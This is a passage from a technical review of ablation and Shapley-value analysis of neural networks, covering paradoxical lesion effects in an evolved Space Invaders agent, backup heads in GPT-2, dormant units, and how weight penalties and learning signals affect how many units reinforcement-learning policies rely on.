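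Unit 0 is the output for "no action". An input called unit −4 excites it, and its self-loop inhibits it. In the intact network, this inhibition keeps unit 0's activation low, so the agent chooses other actions. Without the self-loop, the input drives unit 0 up until it exceeds the other outputs, and the agent freezes. Removing the input as well leaves nothing to drive unit 0, so the agent plays normally again. Cutting only the input does no harm because the self-loop was already suppressing its effect.

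Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second injury restores function lost after the first. The best-known example is the Sprague effect, found in experiments on cat vision in the 1960s.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated how much each single ablation changed the correlations between units. Ablations that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more, so the two measures seemed to confirm each other, but neither matched the results of removing parts in combination.

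Fakhar and Hilgetag cite a similar warning from 2017, when Jonas and Kording switched off every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Each transistor performed a simple operation unrelated to any particular video game, but some seemed specific to one game because it would not start without them.

### Averaging over combinations

The Shapley value takes combinations into account. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among the members of a coalition. For a network, one starts with every unit switched off and switches them on in some order, recording how much each unit changes the performance when it joins. A unit's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all n! possible orders:

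φᵢ = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

S is the set of units that come before unit i in the order, and v(S) is the performance when only the units in S are working.

The pairwise interaction compares what two units contribute together with what each contributes when the other is off:

Iᵢⱼ = φ₍ᵢⱼ₎ − φᵢ(j off) − φⱼ(i off),

where φ₍ᵢⱼ₎ is the Shapley value of the pair treated as a single unit. A positive interaction means that the pair contributes more than the two separate amounts, and a negative one means that the units overlap.

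Some invented scores show how this works for the two connections to unit 0:

| Working connections | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 300 |
| Self-loop only | 300 |
| Input only | 50 |
| Both | 300 |

Removing the self-loop from the intact network lowers the score by 250 points, while removing the input does not change it. Single ablation therefore shows that the self-loop matters but does not show that the input does.

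With two connections there are only two orders. The self-loop adds 0 if it joins first and 250 if it joins after the input, so its Shapley value is +125. The input changes the score by −250 if it joins first and by 0 if it joins second, so its value is −125. Together the two connections contribute 300 − 300 = 0. The interaction is therefore

0 − 0 − (−250) = +250.

The two Shapley values add up to 0, the score with both connections minus the score with neither. In any network, the values add up to the intact network's performance minus its performance with every part switched off. Fakhar and Hilgetag equate the sum with the intact network's score of 337, which is correct only if the network scores zero with every part switched off.

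The real network has far too many possible orders to try them all, so they sampled 1,000 orders of the units and 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 different combinations. Among the connections, the self-loop had the highest Shapley value, and the input from unit −4 was the only one with a large negative value. These two connections also had the strongest positive interaction.

Unit 0 had the highest value of all the units. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this to its self-loop, but that can't be the whole explanation. Removing the unit removes the harmful input along with the self-loop, and in the invented example this changes nothing. Removing unit 0 from the intact network barely reduced performance, so its high average must come from networks that were already missing other units. Fakhar and Hilgetag don't explain what unit 0 does in those networks.

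The published wiring diagram doesn't explain how the inhibition works. In the diagram, unit 0 takes the maximum of its inputs instead of their sum, and an inhibitory signal can't lower a maximum. Either the label is wrong or some further detail of the unit makes the self-loop inhibitory, but neither possibility changes the ablation results.

It is unclear how common such arrangements are. Fakhar and Hilgetag consider this one wasteful and suboptimal, because evolution added a self-loop to cancel an input that it could have removed. The usual training methods for policies adjust all the weights gradually and might have weakened the input instead.

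### Earlier work on evolved agents

The method grew out of research on evolved agents like those with command neurons. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) gave each unit a contribution value, choosing the values that together best predicted performance after multiple lesions. These predictions were significantly better than those from single lesions. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) based the contributions on the Shapley value. Their method required measured or estimated performance under every combination of lesions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), by the same group, introduced versions for larger networks and tested them on food-foraging agents with up to 100 neural elements.

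The values can also measure how widely a network spreads a function across its units. Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006), in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, evolved agents that had to stand still on food for an exact number of steps before eating it. The networks had ten units besides the inputs, so the researchers could test all 1,024 combinations. They scaled the contributions to add up to 1 and calculated

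D = 1 − (standard deviation of the contributions) / √((N − 1)/N²),

where N is the number of units. D is 0 if one unit does everything and 1 if all units contribute equally. It rose as the required wait increased from one step to six, so agents that had to count further relied on more of their units. The same network design can therefore give different answers to the question of single units or many, depending on the task.

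D can't distinguish a summed code from interaction, because it uses only one number per unit. It also stays between 0 and 1 only if no contribution is negative. Two units with contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 would give D = −1.

A unit can have a negative contribution to one task and still help with another. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied the method to published experiments on the worm *C. elegans*, in which biologists had destroyed different combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons. One pair, ASH, had a negative contribution to finding attractive chemicals, but other experiments had shown that it helps the worm avoid toxic ones. Similarly, a unit that makes a robot slow down before a turn could have a negative contribution to its speed and a positive one to staying upright.

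Kaufman and colleagues had results for only 31 of the 256 combinations and used a statistical model to predict the rest. The model explained between 65 and 80 per cent of the variance in the results, depending on the chemical. Researchers can test many more of the combinations in an artificial network, so they need to predict fewer of the results.

### Activity and contribution

Thousands of ablations would be unnecessary if recordings showed how much each unit contributes. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using a recurrent network that had learned to continue a chaotic signal. They calculated a Shapley value for every unit at every time step, with the output signal itself as the measure of performance. This gave each unit a curve of its contribution over time,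 and the curves added up exactly to the network's output.

The units' contributions often looked nothing like their recorded activity. Unit 32 was almost inactive, with activations between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it made a large contribution. The correlation between activity and contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across units. Three units with very similar activity had quite different contributions.

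Part of the mismatch arises because the output is a weighted sum of the activations, so a unit with little activity can have a large effect if its output weight is large. Fakhar and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the units with the largest and smallest output weights. Anyone with access to the network can correct for this effect of the weights by multiplying each activation by its weight.

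The rest of the mismatch arises because removing a unit changes the activity of the others. This makes the contributions harder to interpret, since the network generates a chaotic signal from its own activity, and even a small disturbance can soon make that signal diverge from what it would have been. Some of the contribution that the method assigns to unit 32 may be this divergence.

Although the network was not a policy, policies have a similar problem when an ablation changes what the agent observes next. Weak activity is therefore not a good reason to ignore a unit.

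### Backups and interactions in language models

Single ablation also fails when units can back each other up. Suppose a cart-pole agent scores 500 if either of two units is working and 0 if neither is. Removing either unit alone leaves the score at 500. Each unit has a Shapley value of 250, and their interaction is 500 − 500 − 500 = −500.

Language models contain backups of this kind. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 chooses the right name in sentences about Mary and John. They removed attention heads, the components that move information between words. Three heads write the right name to the output. The model's preference for that name was originally 2.57, and removing the three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads took over. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

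Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact network may not distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore remove the main heads first, then test how much more each remaining head matters than before. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.60 and their method scored 0.94. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score was only about 0.40, so the method finds the backups only when the main heads are the ones removed.

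Removing more units can also do less harm. In the same model and on the same task, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replaced the activations of heads with those from a different sentence. Replacing the activations of all 144 heads lowered the preference for the right name by 3.68, while replacing those of only the 26 heads known to carry out the task lowered it by at least 4.7.

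Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the effect of removing a group of components is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. For 26 heads, there are about 67 million interaction terms. Most may be close to zero, but removing heads one at a time doesn't show which ones are.

Some evidence suggests that the interactions matter less. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested pairs of the most important neurons in two other language models, 184 pairs in one and 43 in the other. The interactions were inconsistent and did not add up to a useful correction, so the paper treats the sum of single effects as a good first approximation. However, it chose neurons that were important by themselves, which would exclude a backup neuron that matters only once another is removed. It also averaged over 16 prompts, so an interaction that helps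 on some prompts and hurts on others would look like noise.

The strongest reason to doubt findings about single units comes from research on making language models smaller. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, asks whether researchers can identify the parts of a model that matter for reasoning, so that they can delete the rest. One experiment removed neurons and measured how much worse the model predicted its own reasoning text on school mathematics problems. Removing a single neuron typically had an effect of 0.000024, about a quarter of the smallest change the experiment could reliably detect. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons.

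Mishra also removed 50 groups of 100 neurons, one group at a time, and compared the effect of each removal with the sum of the effects of removing the group's neurons individually. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which would mean that removing the neurons improves the predictions, but removing the whole group made them worse in 45 cases.

Mishra's explanation, that the neurons' effects cancel out, can't account for the mismatch, because positive and negative effects would also cancel in the sum, which would still match the group's effect. A mismatch requires either interactions or measurement error, and error is a serious possibility. A small bias in the same direction for every neuron would explain why the sums are all negative, whereas random errors would have made some of them positive. Mishra reports that the method for scoring neurons was an approximation that had failed a validation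 test against real ablations. The result is good evidence that researchers can't yet measure the effects of single neurons in this model, but weaker evidence that the neurons work jointly.

The model's training also makes the result weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. The neuron tests used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning directly shaped only the larger model's reasoning. The small model also has 250,880 of these neurons, so each one is a far smaller fraction of the network than a single unit in a typical control policy.

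### What the Shapley value leaves out

Removing units in combination solves some of these problems but takes much more computation. For a layer of 400 units, removing them in 1,000 random orders would require testing about 400,000 damaged networks. If each played 16 games, as in the Space Invaders study, that would be 6.4 million episodes. The layer also has 79,800 pairs of units. Sampling and better estimates reduce the computation, and *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to modern deep networks.

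Another problem is that many of the damaged networks barely work. In a random order, a unit is as likely to be added early as late, so in about half of the comparisons at least half of the other units are off. A unit's average therefore depends heavily on its effect in networks that may never occur in practice.

The results also depend on how units are switched off. When Soligo and colleagues reversed the weights of a module in a grid-world policy, the return fell about twice as much as when they disabled it. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues used a gentler method, in which a removed unit fired at random but kept its normal average rate. Even so, the combined activity of many such units may be unlike anything the network normally produces.

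Shapley values measure how much each unit or connection contributes to behaviour but don't reveal the mechanism, as Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge. They found out why the agent froze by examining the wiring and activity around the two connections they had identified using these values. This examination would be much harder in a network with thousands of units.

The Shapley value is still one number per unit, which is its most important limit for the dispute over joint activity. To show that the formula takes interactions into account, *Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives the example of two neurons that help when both are present or both are absent, and do harm when only one is present. But if performance is equally good with both neurons and with neither, each has a Shapley value of zero, the same as a neuron that does nothing.

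Something similar happens in the earlier example in which the action is h1 − h2 and both units carry the same irrelevant signal. Let performance be the mean squared error with a minus sign. It is 0 with both units, −9 with only h1, −10 with only h2 and −1 with neither. The Shapley value of h2 is

½ × [(−10 + 1) + (0 + 9)] = 0,

even though removing h2 from the intact network raises the error from 0 to 9. This time single ablation finds the essential unit and the Shapley value misses it.

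The interaction between h1 and h2 is 0 + 9 + 10 − 1 = 18, so calculating interactions as well would reveal the problem. But this interaction comes entirely from squaring the error, since the units' effects on the action add up. The Space Invaders result has the same ambiguity, because Fakhar and Hilgetag measured interactions in the score. Even if excitation and inhibition added up inside unit 0, the interaction in the score could still be strong, because the agent freezes only when the "no action" output is the largest.

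### An experiment on a standard policy

A better test would measure both the action and the return in a policy trained by a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A policy with two hidden layers of 64 units that controls a simulated walking robot would be small enough for this test. Because training runs differ, the researcher should train at least ten policies from different random starting points.

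The researcher first saves observations from episodes with the intact network and feeds them to the damaged networks, so that a fall can't distort the comparison. To remove units, the researcher replaces their activations with their averages, then records how the action changes for each observation. The researcher removes each unit alone, then every pair and several thousand random groups of up to about ten units, most of which should leave the robot able to walk.

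The question is then how well the single effects predict the effects of the larger groups. The first hidden layer is the most informative place to ask it, because effects in the last hidden layer add up almost by design. The possible results would support different views:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Single effects add up, and a few units account for most of the change | Single units |
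| Single effects add up, but most units contribute a little | A summed code |
| The sum fails, but adding pairwise terms corrects it | Interaction between units |
| The strong pairwise terms fall within separate sets of units, each affecting different movements | Groups |
| Removing a few directions has more specific effects than removing the same number of units | Directions |

To find backup units, the researcher should also remove the most important units and test all the others again, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads. Finally, the researcher should let the damaged policies control the robot to see which changes in the action affect its walking. Removing a unit might alter many actions slightly without ever making the robot fall.

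Nobody seems to have done this for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment would take little compute by current standards, since the two layers have only 4,032 pairs of units in total and testing them on saved observations doesn't require running the simulator. It would not test the path view, which depends on the order of the network's states.

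## How training affects whether behaviour rests on few units or many

Some results already suggest that whether behaviour rests on few units or many may differ from one trained policy to the next. A penalty on long connections split grid-world policies into modules, and stronger correlations between units and actions went with higher returns in only one of the three tasks in the 2020 control study. If training determines how many units a behaviour depends on, it makes more sense to ask which features of training increase or decrease that number.

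### Penalties on weights

The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. Dixit and colleagues trained networks with a hidden layer of 200 units to recognise handwritten digits, using either no penalty on the weights, an L1 penalty (on the sum of their absolute values) or an L2 penalty (on the sum of their squares). All the networks reached more than 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers then ranked the units by Shapley value and removed the top 40. Accuracy fell to chance, about 10 per cent, in the networks trained with either penalty, and to 50 per cent in those trained without one. They repeated the experiment ten times for each type of training.

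Removing the other 160 units and keeping only the top 40 did no harm to the penalised networks and only slight harm to the others, so 40 units were nearly enough in every case. The main difference is that in networks trained without the penalty, the other 160 units could do much of the job without the top 40. The unpenalised networks therefore had more spare capacity, but this doesn't mean that they needed more units to act together.

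A small calculation suggests why penalties have this effect. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, and its contribution is their product. A total contribution of 1 can come from one unit with both weights at 1, or from two units that contribute 0.5 each, with all four weights at about 0.71. The L2 penalty is 2 in both cases. The L1 penalty is 2 for one unit and 2.83 for two, so it favours concentrating the contribution in one unit. Both penalties shrink the weights of units that contribute nothing. The calculation fits the finding that removing the top 40 units did more damage under L1 than under L2.

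To measure the spread of the work, Dixit and colleagues square each unit's contribution c, divide by the total to get a share p, and calculate

D = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N) / ln N.

The "index of distributed computation" is 0 if one unit does everything and 1 if all N units contribute equally. In the same networks, it was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for the digit 1, so harder digits used more units. The index fell as the networks grew wider, especially with a penalty.

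Part of that fall could come from the scale itself. If 20 units share the work equally, D is 0.77 in a layer of 50 units and 0.57 in a layer of 200. N to the power D is 20 in both cases, so it is better for comparing layers of different sizes. Squaring also makes a harmful unit count as much as a helpful one. In the unpenalised networks, some units helped with certain digits and hurt others, which may have raised the index.

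Penalties also affect whether large weights are a good guide to importance. With L1, units with larger weights generally had higher Shapley values. Without a penalty, the two were almost unrelated in networks of up to about 50 units. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, studied the same assumption for single connections, which they call "weight-level neurons". At most about 25 per cent of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth that mattered most for accuracy, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. They acknowledge that the importance ranking is noisy, because removing one connection barely changes a large network's accuracy. Their result is a reason not to select units by weight alone, but they didn't measure what whole units do.

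### The nearest tests on policies

Nobody seems to have removed the top fifth of units from policies trained with and without weight penalties. *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that earlier deep reinforcement learning work mostly left out such penalties, so many of the policies researchers study may resemble the classifiers trained without them. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that networks made sparse with an L1 penalty played Breakout and Space Invaders as well as dense ones when training updated the hidden weights, but it did not measure how much removing units hurt performance.

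*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), an older study, compared ablations across training conditions. It trained two simulated robot arms to reach a target, using either normal images or images whose colours and textures changed at random. The task mattered more than the type of images. Removing single channels hardly affected one arm, while the other, which had a harder task, depended heavily on a few channels in the first layer. The results did not support the researchers' expectation that random changes would produce more redundant networks, which would suffer less from the loss of a channel. The researchers tested only the best of five training runs in each condition.

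Training on random images also made the arms rely more on memory, meaning activity carried over time in the recurrent layer. When the researchers fixed that layer's state at its average, arms trained on normal images still reached at least 92 per cent of the targets. Success fell much further in arms trained on random images, in one case from 98 to 66 per cent.

Norton's Atari agents provide the best evidence on how many units a policy uses. The table shows how many of the 64 units were active in the layer after the image-processing layers. Those image-processing layers either stayed frozen at their random initial weights or learned with the rest of the network. "Random repeats" means the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one.

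| Game | Image layers frozen | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, no random repeats | 1–3 | 58–64 |
| Pong, random repeats introduced gradually | 5–11 | 63–64 |
| Breakout, random repeats | 17–25 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders, random repeats | 42 | 61 |

Neither group had a penalty that favoured few units. Norton suggests that trainable image layers can supply the same useful signal to many units, while frozen layers offer only a few useful combinations. In Pong, when the image layers were frozen, layers of 32, 64 and 128 units all ended up with 3 to 14 active units, and the random seed affected that number more than the layer's width did.

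Counting dimensions gives a different picture. Norton measured the participation ratio of the following layer's activity,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one of the main directions of activity. It equals k if k directions have equal variance and the rest have none. In Breakout with random repeats, a fully trained agent had 51 active units but a participation ratio of only 3.6. Agents with frozen image layers, trained with random repeats, had far fewer active units but an average ratio of about 14. The fully trained agent thus used more units but fewer dimensions.

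This comparison is not entirely fair, because the fully trained agent scored 298 points and the others about 55. Among agents trained without random repeats, the fully trained agent had a ratio of 8.9, close to the frozen agents' average of 9.5. A direction with little variance can also be essential to the action, so neither count measures how many units or directions the policy needs.

### Learning from rewards or from correct answers

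Kononov and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which the training data give the correct output at every time step. They used each method to train some of the recurrent networks of 250 units described earlier to judge noisy signals. Training stopped at 95 per cent accuracy in both cases.

The networks trained by reinforcement had about as many units for positive signals as for negative signals, while the supervised networks had uneven numbers. Kononov and colleagues think that balance prevents over-specialisation and makes a network more robust, but they did not remove units to test this. Balance also doesn't show how many units the behaviour depends on, since two groups of five are as balanced as two groups of a hundred.

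The researchers then left the signal on for much longer than in a normal trial to see where the activity settled. Supervised networks almost always settled at a fixed point. Networks trained by reinforcement also used fixed points to hold the final decision, but while the signal was on, their activity often settled into an oscillation that never exactly repeated. This was most common when the signal was ambiguous. But the oscillation may not have time to develop in a normal trial. The researchers leave testing whether disrupting it harms the decision to future work.

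When the researchers drew the initial weights from a wider range, oscillations became much more common after reinforcement learning but hardly changed after supervised learning. Networks trained by reinforcement also had more silent units when the range was wider, so the number of working units depended partly on the choice of range. The two methods differed in more than their source of feedback, because the reinforcement-learning algorithm also learns to predict future reward.

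Networks can differ even when only the random seed changes. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical settings, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures for the same task and training objective. However, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) argues that training can favour simple solutions so strongly that different networks end up with effectively the same one, and that networks with different-looking activity may still share the same underlying dynamics. Two policies could therefore use different numbers of units and still have the same explanation on the path view.

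### Memorising and selective units

The idea that training affects reliance on single units goes back to Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They trained image classifiers on data in which some or all of the labels were random, so the networks had to memorise them. As they removed more and more units in random order, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images also lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst.

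This is consistent with the result for weight penalties, even though penalties usually help networks to generalise, because the effect of removing units depends on which ones the researchers removed. Suppose one network relies on 40 of its 200 units and another relies on all 200. Removing 20 units at random takes about four useful units from the first network and 20 from the second. Removing the 40 most important units takes every useful unit from the first but leaves the second with 160. A network can therefore withstand random damage well because it relies on few units. Morcos and colleagues similarly expected memorising networks to be fragile because they use more of their capacity.

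They also tested whether the units that respond most selectively are the important ones. Their measure was

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is a unit's average activation for its preferred class and r is its average for all the others. In a digit classifier, selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage from removing a unit. In networks trained on photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. These results don't show the link between memorising and selective units that Meyes and colleagues drew on in the cart-pole study.

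Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, also made units less selective and networks more robust to their removal. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, protected memorising networks against the removal of units only up to roughly the fraction it had switched off.

Later studies qualified the finding about selectivity. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a unit could badly damage the recognition of particular classes while hardly affecting overall accuracy. The equivalent in a robot's policy would be a unit that matters only when the robot is about to fall, so removing it might barely change the average return. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that testing whether a network needed to learn selective units requires changing selectivity during training, because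 removing units from a trained network can't show this.

Network size may matter as well. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) looked for units with similar activity in independently trained language and vision models. The number of these shared units grew roughly as the total number of units to the power 0.5 to 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units would have about four times as many shared units, so the proportion that are shared would fall by about 60 per cent. The shared units became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained mixed in what they responded to.

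Dravid and colleagues removed all 2,672 shared units, about 7 per cent of the total, from one small language model. This harmed the model far more than removing the same number of other units from the same layers. A minority of selective units can therefore be important as a group, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are important because they are selective. It also doesn't show that policies develop in the same way as they grow.

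### Dormant units

Reinforcement learning can also leave many units doing almost nothing. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each unit the score

s = (the unit's average absolute activation) / (the average of this quantity across its layer).

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. With the threshold at zero, the number of dormant units rose steadily as agents learned to play Atari games. More training updates per step of experience produced more dormant units. Removing them during training did not affect performance.

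Units seem to go dormant mainly because the training targets keep changing, as they do when an agent learns from its own estimates of future reward. In an image classifier, the number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed but rose when the researchers repeatedly shuffled them. The number also rose in agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, but fell when those agents had fixed targets.

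Dormant units complicate any claim about the share of units that matter. Suppose half the units in a layer of 64 are dormant and the other half contribute equally. The index of distributed computation is then 0.83, even though the active units all contribute the same amount. Removing the top 20 per cent of units in the whole layer would remove about 40 per cent of the active ones. A difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning could therefore reflect how many units went dormant rather than how evenly the remaining units contribute.

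Counting the important units requires ablations as well as recordings, because a unit's activity doesn't reliably show whether it matters. In one of the robot arms, a channel looked "dead" when the researchers searched for images that would activate it, but removing it cut success from 81 to 72 per cent. Conversely, in some of Norton's agents for Freeway, a game about crossing a road, removing all the active units in one layer had no effect, because an agent can score fairly well by always moving up.

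### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To test the effect of a weight penalty, a researcher should train policies on the same task, with the same algorithm, layer sizes and type of unit, and change only the penalty. The researcher should use each random seed twice, once with the penalty and once without, so that both networks start from the same weights. Ten or more pairs would show how much of the difference comes from chance. The researcher should compare the policies when they reach the same return, since a weaker policy may use fewer units because it does less.

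Learning signals are harder to compare, because a policy's actions determine what it observes. One option is to use supervised learning to train a second network of the same size to copy a finished policy's actions on recorded observations. Both networks would then solve the same task, and the researcher could test them on the same data. The copy would have learned without exploring, so this comparison tests the whole training method and not the reward signal alone.

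The researcher should then run three separate tests on every network: removing the most important fifth of its units, removing a random fifth, and removing everything except the most important fifth. Before testing, the researcher should identify the dormant units, then report results both for the whole layer and for the working units alone. If penalised policies fail without their most important fifth while their unpenalised counterparts keep much of their return, the result from digit classifiers extends to policies. If the results vary as much between seeds as between penalties, researchers will have to determine separately for each trained network whether its behaviour rests on few units or many.
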